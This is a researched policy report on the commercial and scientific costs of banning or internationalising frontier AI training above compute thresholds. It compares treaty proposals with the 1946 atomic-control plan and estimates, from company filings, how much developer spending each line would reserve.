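# The commercial and scientific costs of reserving frontier AI for international control, and whether states and companies would accept them

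## What a reserved tier is, and where the lines have been proposed

Several proposals for the international control of artificial intelligence would let companies, universities and states keep doing most AI work, but not the most advanced part, usually the training of the largest models. An agreement between governments would either give that part to an international body or forbid it. That part is the reserved tier, and the rule that separates it from other AI work is the line. The proposals come mainly from people who fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and who doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it.

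The cost of such a division would depend on where the line is drawn. Governments faced the same problem with atomic energy. In 1946 the US State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. A board led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had written it for a committee led by Dean Acheson. States never carried out the report's plan, but its fifth chapter examines what to reserve in unusual detail.

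### The 1946 division

The board rejected a complete monopoly and looked for the smallest part of atomic energy that had to be reserved. It thought an international agency with exclusive rights over every use of atomic energy would disrupt American industry, irritate the people who had to live under it and in time lose their support. These disadvantages might be great enough to put effective international control "beyond realization".

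It classed an activity as "dangerous" if the installation, as it stood or after subtle alterations, solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality, and turning either into a weapon. A "safe" activity was one that, with minimal supervision, could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended.

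The dangerous list covered prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enriching uranium, the reactors that make plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. It included mining even though ore is many steps away from a bomb. The safe list covered radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors and, as a more marginal case, power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts running on denatured fuel. Denatured fuel is uranium or plutonium mixed with a substance that makes it unsuitable for explosives but still usable in reactors. The board estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs from it.

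These lists follow the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that supply a reactor and deal with its spent fuel. Miners dig up uranium ore and refiners purify it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, so most reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent. The same technology can enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent suited to a bomb. Inside the reactor, some of the remaining uranium turns into plutonium, which reprocessing separates from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing are the steps where a civilian plant comes closest to a military one, and the later disputes over fuel-cycle rights concern states' claims that they are entitled to do both on their own territory.

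The board also estimated how much of atomic power its line would reserve. Safe power reactors needed material that only dangerous plants could make, and those plants would generate a good deal of power as a by-product. The board expected the dangerous plants to supply about as many kilowatts as the safe reactors, so about half of atomic power would be an international monopoly and the rest would be open to competition. This estimate measures kilowatts rather than money and covers only power. Under the same line, almost all tracer research would have been open, while all uranium mining would have been reserved.

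In AI, no physical coupling of this kind fixes the ratio of reserved to open work, so the reserved share can be tiny or very large depending on where the line is drawn. But open work still depends on reserved work, as it did under the 1946 plan, in which the international agency would have kept making fuel for everyone else's reactors. An AI agreement that bans the reserved work for everyone leaves companies with the models that exist when it takes effect, plus whatever they can train below the line.

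### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. It begins with pre-training on huge collections of data. Post-training is further training of an existing model to change or improve its behaviour. Inference is running a trained model to answer users or do work, which does not change the parameters.

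A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measures the computation used in a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and an H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the quantity by ten.

Governments already use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. As *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Those rules attach duties to large models, while the proposals for a reserved tier would use a compute threshold to stop them from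 being trained.

Proposals use FLOP partly for practical reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it would rather limit capabilities directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. They can estimate the training FLOP before they start, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the figure.

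### Where the lines run

The strictest published line comes from the same institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, and it would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their buyers that would halt training above a threshold. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years while states build international institutions. *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on both training and running AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten,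 2026) compares the numbers in all four proposals, and the table draws on that comparison.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on processing speed | Leaves open | Gives the reserved work to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | Inference on existing models; small training runs; authorised carve-outs | Nobody |
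| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate tier | No fixed limit | Training below the threshold | Nobody, while the pause lasts |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁷ | Training below 10²⁵ FLOP; licensed training up to the ban | One international entity |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; reporting above 10¹⁸ | Training and inference below the caps, under safety rules | Nobody, until states agree to lift the cap |

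The entry for the Pause Button relies on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading of 10²⁵ FLOP as a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves mention the figure only as an example from regulatory proposals, in which runs above it attract more scrutiny. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knows how the figure was intended in the first.

The proposed lines differ greatly in whom they would affect. MIRI puts the cost of a run at 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run at 10²⁷ would cost around a billion. A ban at the lower line would affect university consortia and small start-ups, while a ban at the higher one would affect only organisations that can spend at the scale of a large industrial project. Advocates have not settled on a line either. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft by Miotti and a co-author,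 proposed a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹. The line in Miotti's later plan is a thousand times higher.

### What stays permitted, and who holds the rest

Scher and colleagues would let people keep running every model that predates the agreement, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For today's AI business, this is the most valuable permission in the proposal. They count between 50 and 100 models above that threshold as of mid-2025 and concede that nobody could recall the ones whose weights are already public. Owners could also modify old models with up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training. Anyone could train new models freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit code and data for review, use only approved methods, and obtain written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Carve-outs could exempt safety evaluations,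 self-driving vehicles and medical technology, in some cases even above 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is otherwise banned. The draft also forbids research that would make small training runs more powerful.

Chips would stay privately owned. A large data centre could remain where it is, under inspection, and run old models or do work unrelated to AI. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines into a bigger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

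Keep the Future Human leaves far more training open but is stricter about use in one respect. Its top risk tier covers deployment as well as training, so a model above 10²⁷ FLOP could not be run at all until states agreed to raise the cap. No system trained when Aguirre wrote had reached that figure. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a fine-tuned model's total includes the FLOP used to train its base model, and the total for a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, includes the larger model's training. A company therefore could not get under the cap by distilling a forbidden model into a small one. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead gives post-training of an old model its own allowance.

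The cap on speed could also restrict commercial services. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100, a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips, and the 10¹⁹ in *A Narrow Path* to roughly 10,000. If Aguirre's limit applied to all the copies of a popular model together, a company with hundreds of millions of users might reach it through ordinary traffic. If it applied to one connected system working on one stream of outputs, few products would come near it. His definition refers to the computation behind a series of outputs, which favours the second reading, but one of his approximations uses the speed of the whole cluster that performs the inference. A treaty would have to specify which reading applies, and the choice would affect a good deal of revenue.

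Only *A Narrow Path* follows the 1946 pattern and hands the reserved work to an international body. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes that plan as sending all frontier development through a single international entity. He supports it but expects it to need even more political will than his own proposal, an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would oversee computation without building models. Scher and colleagues would forbid the work for as long as the danger lasts, possibly decades, although they list a globally monitored development project among the conditions that might allow the restrictions to end. For a company shut out of frontier training, an international project and a ban have the same immediate effect. Unlike a ban, however, an international project could later share new models with those who gave up the right to train them.

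### Why the lowest line lies below the frontier

The cluster rule of Scher and colleagues shows how a limit on chips supports a limit on training. A group could keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without any monitoring. At 8-bit precision an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run job uses about half of that, so 16 chips deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second.

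At this rate, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the ban by accident, and someone trying to cheat with so few chips would have to keep them running all that time. The same chips would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in a little over a week, but reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take them two thousand years.

A line at 10²⁴ FLOP was below the compute used to train the better models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI did not consider such models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the line below them because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and because a line set too high could not be corrected afterwards.

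The expected delay was a further reason, since MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. By one estimate it cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing, about where DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B stood. MIRI suspected that the true pace was faster. Scher and colleagues also point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships.

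A low line is harder to police, which MIRI admits and accepts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. On the assumptions of the example above, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little more than a day but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. With 1,000 chips, the times are under two weeks and more than thirty years. The lowest line therefore offers the widest margin against dangerous training, but a small hidden facility could cross it most easily.

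### The objection that compute is a poor measure of danger

Critics of FLOP limits object that training compute is only a loose measure of a model's ability, and proponents largely agree. With better data or a better algorithm, a smaller training run can produce a stronger model. Post-training and extra compute at inference can add abilities that the size of the pre-training run would not predict. Experts also disagree about how to count some operations. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human treats compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, so it adds legal liability and safety licences that depend on how autonomous, general and capable a system is.

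A FLOP line will restrict some harmless work, such as a large scientific model that could never act on its own, so the drafts need carve-outs. It will also miss some dangerous work, and once that becomes plain the line will have to be lowered. The drafts provide for this. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the approval of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The 1946 board likewise said of its own line that "it will not stay fixed". A company deciding whether to build a data centre would have to consider both the current threshold and the chance that it will be lowered during the building's lifetime. Estimates of what each line would reserve today therefore understate the loss that an investor would fear.

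### The kinds of cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. These losses fall on different people and have different remedies.

Stranded investment is money already spent on assets that a new rule makes much less valuable, such as a cluster built for training runs that the line forbids. If the owner may keep the chips and rent them out for inference, the loss is only the difference between what the two uses earn. That difference could still be large if many owners switched to inference at once and prices fell. If a government seized the hardware, the owner might be compensated. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires payment when the state takes private property for public use.

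Forgone revenue is the income companies would have earned from models that nobody will now train. It can be much larger than the stranded investment, because investors value AI companies on their expected future sales. It is also much harder to prove in a claim for compensation. Customers lose too, since they would have benefited from the better models.

Lost research covers the experiments that stop, including university work with no commercial purpose. Some stop because of limits on the size of training runs and the rest because of bans on certain topics, so a high FLOP threshold does not by itself protect science.

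States bear the loss of national capacity. Many governments now pay for sovereign AI, meaning models or computing capacity under their own control, and a line can end such a programme or freeze it at a modest level. The same line harms countries in different ways. The leader loses its advantage, while a follower loses the chance to build its own frontier model, though the line also stops the leader from pulling further ahead.

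A state can lose autonomy even if it bears none of the other costs. A state with no AI industry and no plan to train a large model would strand no chips and forgo no sales by accepting the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would still be letting the United States and China decide what its laboratories may train in the future. Compensation can make up for stranded chips, and assured supply, a guarantee of access to the technology, can replace some of the missing capacity, but neither returns that decision to the state.

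## Company accounts and compute estimates: how much AI investment each line would reserve

AI companies do not report spending by the size of each training run, so their accounts do not directly show how much of it a ban on runs above 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP would affect. Outsiders estimate the amount by working out how much computing capacity each frontier developer uses, and then how the developer splits it between final training runs, other R&D, and inference. Most of the published estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI chips and finances.

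### Chip sales, power capacity, filings and leaks

Chip sales give the widest measure. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated, largely from sellers' financial reports, that buyers had taken about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of these were not yet running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were running at that date if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time during 2025 from about three months to weeks, but Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company takes delivery, so the delay between sale and use may be longer than the installation time.

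Power capacity gives a better measure for a single company, if the company discloses it. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but it had to guess the mix of chip generations, because newer chips do more work per watt. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 by plausible hourly prices and got a broadly similar number.

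Stock-market filings are the most reliable source for totals, but accounting categories rarely match the ones a treaty would need. The R&D compute figure of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, covers fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware Z.ai owns. Journalists can also misread a category. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's research computing at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which is more than the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for all compute and infrastructure in those months. The larger number probably includes researchers' pay.

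OpenAI filed for a share sale on June 8, 2026, according to the investment-data company PitchBook (2026), but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, does not expect the sale until 2027. The company has not published a prospectus, so public information about its spending comes from leaks. The best breakdown of that spending covers 2024 and comes from documents that investors received in September of that year, so its fourth-quarter figures are projections.

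### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for the five developers with the most compute. The table pairs these estimates with the main evidence for each company.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
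| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip fleet, minus cloud customers and other uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about its rival, reported cloud bills, one large campus |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip fleet, minus feeds and advertising |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two data centres in Memphis |

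The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the world's working AI chips if installation takes one quarter and 51 per cent if it takes two. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably used less than half. The newer estimates still support that conclusion, but only weakly if installation is slow. A line at the frontier would not affect most of the work done on the rest of the world's chips, which includes ranking social-media posts, serving cloud customers, running open-weight models and training models for images, biology or robots.

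The leaders' share has probably risen since. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Global supply is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In an illustrative Epoch AI scenario, the top two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. A line drawn in 2030 could therefore reserve a much larger part of the industry than the same line drawn now.

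### Final runs and everything that precedes them

Before the final training run, which produces a named model, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of the R&D compute budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and published their R&D compute spending.

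For the final runs themselves, Denain and Wu took published or estimated FLOP counts and converted them into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. They varied it between 15 and 35 per cent for pre-training, with lower values for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model is scored on practice tasks. They also varied the price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, and drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much the estimate changed. They matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model some months before its release.

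One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's spending on final runs, and it could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs make up about 12 per cent of MiniMax's R&D spending. That figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes the cost of Hailuo's experiments. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively more on final runs because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not.

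All these shares are of spending, but the proposed lines are set in computing operations (FLOP). Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs take a larger share of operations than of spending. If final runs were twice as efficient as experiments, OpenAI's final runs would account for 9.6 per cent of spending but about 17.5 per cent of R&D operations.

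### OpenAI in 2024, worked through

According to the leaked documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. They also show $1 billion for research compute, as one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spreads over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. Since nobody outside knows how OpenAI separates research from training, Epoch AI then combined them:

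R&D compute = 3 + 2 = $5 billion.

Rounding inference up to $2 billion gives a total of $7 billion. Final runs of released models, GPT-4.5 above all, took about $0.5 billion. A rule that reserved only those runs would have taken

0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 7 per cent

of OpenAI's compute spending, and a rule that reserved all its R&D would have taken

5 ÷ 7 ≈ 71 per cent.

With inference at the unrounded $1.8 billion, the share for all R&D is 74 per cent. A larger correction would lower both shares, because the leaked figures presumably leave out what Microsoft pays to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI put this extra compute at about a quarter of OpenAI's own total for 2025. If the proportion was the same in 2024, all R&D was 57 per cent of the compute devoted to OpenAI's models, and final runs were just under 6 per cent.

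### Anthropic, and the shares since

Epoch AI based its 2025 figures for Anthropic on reports in *The Information*, a technology news site. The reports gave $4.1 billion for training, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent. The margin implies that serving customers cost the other 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Compute spending therefore came to $6.8 billion, of which R&D was 60 per cent. If final runs took a tenth of R&D, as at OpenAI, reserving them would have taken about 6 per cent of compute spending, or nearly 14 per cent at MiniMax's ratio.

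Anthropic's prospectus allows a check on the total. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, gives compute costs of $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and its revenue figures imply sales of $2.0 billion in the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute that quarter, which implies compute costs of about $3 billion. Compute costs for the year were therefore about $7.4 billion, within a tenth of the estimate from press reports.

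In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, about 27 per cent of the total, so R&D took between half and 73 per cent.

In the next table, the final-run shares for Anthropic, and for OpenAI in 2025, assume that such runs take a tenth of R&D compute.

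| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | Reserved if the line catches final runs only | Reserved if it catches all R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $2bn | 7% | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | 5% | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 6% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $4.5–6.5bn | at least $2.4bn | 5–7% | 50–73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 18% | 79% |
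| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 12% | 95% |

OpenAI's R&D share fell as its users multiplied, but Anthropic's has not clearly fallen, even though its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it was a year earlier. The investment-research firm 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic sells half of its compute to customers in 2026 and expects that proportion to rise once demand for frontier training steadies. The two Chinese companies would lose the largest share of their compute because they have few paying customers to serve, but the sums are tiny compared with those of the American companies.

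### What each proposed line would have caught

The sizes of training runs connect these shares to the thresholds in the proposals. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the utilisation rates Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training, that comes to between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would therefore have stopped none of OpenAI's final runs in 2024. A licensing rule above 10²⁵ would have covered the expensive ones, and a ban at that level would have stopped GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which account for most of the 7 per cent.

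The 10²⁴ FLOP training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would have stopped nearly all the final runs and an unknown share of the experiments. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of that size costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million, and OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs. That could have paid for hundreds of experiments above the limit, but companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, let alone the size of each experiment. A limit on training would not cover synthetic data generation, which counts as inference. But the draft treaty also bans research that makes small runs more powerful, and most of the remaining experiments prepare for runs it forbids. The treaty's cost to a frontier developer is therefore probably much closer to 71 per cent than to 7 per cent.

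OpenAI and Anthropic could now afford a training run at the highest line, 10²⁷ FLOP. On the same assumptions, it would cost between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion, and less on newer chips. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D and a tenth of the R&D to final runs, it has $2.5 billion for them. Anthropic is spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute. If 60 per cent of that goes to R&D and a tenth of the R&D to final runs, it has about $2.4 billion. A cap at this line would not have constrained OpenAI in 2024, but it could now prevent the largest run that either company can afford.

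### Capital spending

Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies account for most of it, spending nearly $700 billion that year according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed that spending at five of these companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw down savings.

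The five leading developers used about 38 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and R&D took between 50 and 70 per cent of compute at the two whose accounts are known best. If the other three divide their compute in the same way, frontier R&D uses roughly 19 to 27 per cent of the world's AI chips, and final training runs use 2 or 3 per cent. If AI investment is a trillion dollars a year, those shares come to roughly $190 billion to $270 billion for all frontier R&D and $20 billion to $30 billion for final runs. These sums are probably too low for 2026, since the leaders are taking a growing share of new chips.

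The loss would fall mostly on American companies. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

### Money that depends on models nobody has trained

A line can also strand investment that it does not cover, because developers order computing capacity years ahead and expect to pay for it by selling better models than they have now. Anthropic's reported commitments range from $542 billion, the lower figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), to $895 billion, which Sacra takes from the November amendment to the prospectus. The higher figure includes short-term contracts and leases that have not started. About half of it falls due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. Tully uses a narrower count of $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of it.

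Anthropic's customers have promised much less. At the end of September they had contracts for another $13.8 billion of services, and many of them may cut their use or leave at short notice.

Lenders and suppliers share the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic project. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, must cover shortfalls on $30 billion of this debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's support and would be repaid last in a default. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google backs part of the rent. A treaty that cut Anthropic's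 income could therefore cause losses at Broadcom, Google, insurers and private-credit funds, even though none of them trains a model under these contracts.

Share prices would probably fall furthest. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and by October they expected a public valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. PitchBook calculates that to justify even the May valuation, Anthropic needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent. Sacra estimates that its revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. If the frontier were fixed, Anthropic would have to earn between four and six times as much from models no better than today's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as using its AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.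 A ban on frontier R&D would prevent every company from pursuing that plan. If the ban took only a tenth off a valuation of $1.8 trillion, shareholders would lose $180 billion, about 75 times what Anthropic may now spend on final training runs in a year.

### Whether inference would absorb the capacity

A company can argue, however, that it would use the chips to serve customers, which the draft treaties mostly allow. If a line had ended all of OpenAI's R&D and the company had moved those chips to inference, its inference capacity would have grown 3.5-fold on 2024 figures (from $2 billion to $7 billion) and twofold on 2025 figures. Anthropic's would have grown 2.5-fold in 2025 and up to 3.7-fold in the first half of 2026. If the line covered only final training runs, the gain would be between 10 and 25 per cent.

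The market has recently absorbed increases of this size. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Yet compute stayed scarce. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30 per cent during 2026, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of SpaceXAI's data centres and part of another. In the third quarter Anthropic was still buying expensive short-term capacity, worth about $5 billion. This suggests that buyers would quickly take up a single transfer of chips from research to inference.

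Orders for later years are harder to classify as reserved or unreserved. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. Using that capacity would require enough paid work that existing models can do.

Some evidence suggests that AI use is growing rapidly as prices fall. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that the number of tokens processed at Vercel, a company that sells tools for building websites and resells access to Claude, rose 59 per cent in July 2026 while spending rose 37 per cent. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and most developers charge by the token. The figures imply that the average price per token fell by about 14 per cent. However, they cover only one platform in one month, and its customers may have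 been responding to better models as well as to lower prices.

Other buyers have begun to hesitate. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that they had not received the value they expected from AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In October, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell by more than 30 per cent while investors compared spending on infrastructure with revenue.

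Anthropic's third quarter comes closest to testing demand for a model that no longer leads. Revenue grew 47 per cent, down from 144 per cent the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, and partly to a possible seasonal dip. Sales still grew by almost half while many users thought the models second-best, which supports the argument that inference can absorb the chips. But Anthropic fell behind competitors that had improved, whereas a treaty would stop everyone, and its customers could still expect better models. All the evidence on demand comes from years in which new models appeared every few months. It gives good reason to expect the first year's freed capacity to sell, but much less reason to expect the same of capacity ordered for the 2030s.

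If demand were weak, prices would fall before machines sat idle. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even spread over ten years without interest, the upfront cost is $3.8 billion a year. An owner who expects $1.5 billion a year in revenue would lose money on the investment but still keep the machines running, because the revenue exceeds the operating cost. That adds to supply and pushes prices down.

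### Prices when the frontier stands still

Customers pay much more for the best model. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, compared with $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. Part of the difference covers the cost of running a larger model, but part of it lasts only until someone else offers the same ability for less. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity skills. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. According to Sacra, the coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and American hosts offer the newer Kimi K3.

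Whether followers catch up with the leaders depends on where the line is set. Under a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, leaders would stop at the cap while followers kept training towards it and, judging by the present gap, reached it within a year. The leaders' models would then be close to a commodity. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, followers would have to stop too, because competitive open-weight models already take more compute than that to train. They could narrow the gap only with the small allowance for post-training. The lowest line would therefore end most frontier R&D but protect the leaders' price advantage better than the highest line would.

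It would not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from each other. Many companies buy from both and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Without new releases, price would matter more. Anthropic estimates that price reductions already lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or roughly 3.5 per cent of third-quarter sales.

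A freeze would also save the leading companies money, at least where they can cancel contracts. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 against revenue of $4.5 billion, and R&D compute accounted for $4.1 billion of the gap. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was nearly seven times the $2.4 billion that Kahn gives as the cost of serving customers, so prices could have fallen by 85 per cent before sales stopped covering that cost. Its fixed commitments allow a much smaller cut. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under its purchase and lease contracts in the year from October 2026. At October's sales rate of $80 billion a year and with unchanged use, a price cut of 13 per cent would bring revenue below those payments, even before Anthropic paid any staff. Its $132 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover the shortfall for some time, but unless use grows faster than prices fall,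 that money would run out long before the payments end.

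## Model counts by country: which national AI programmes each line would catch

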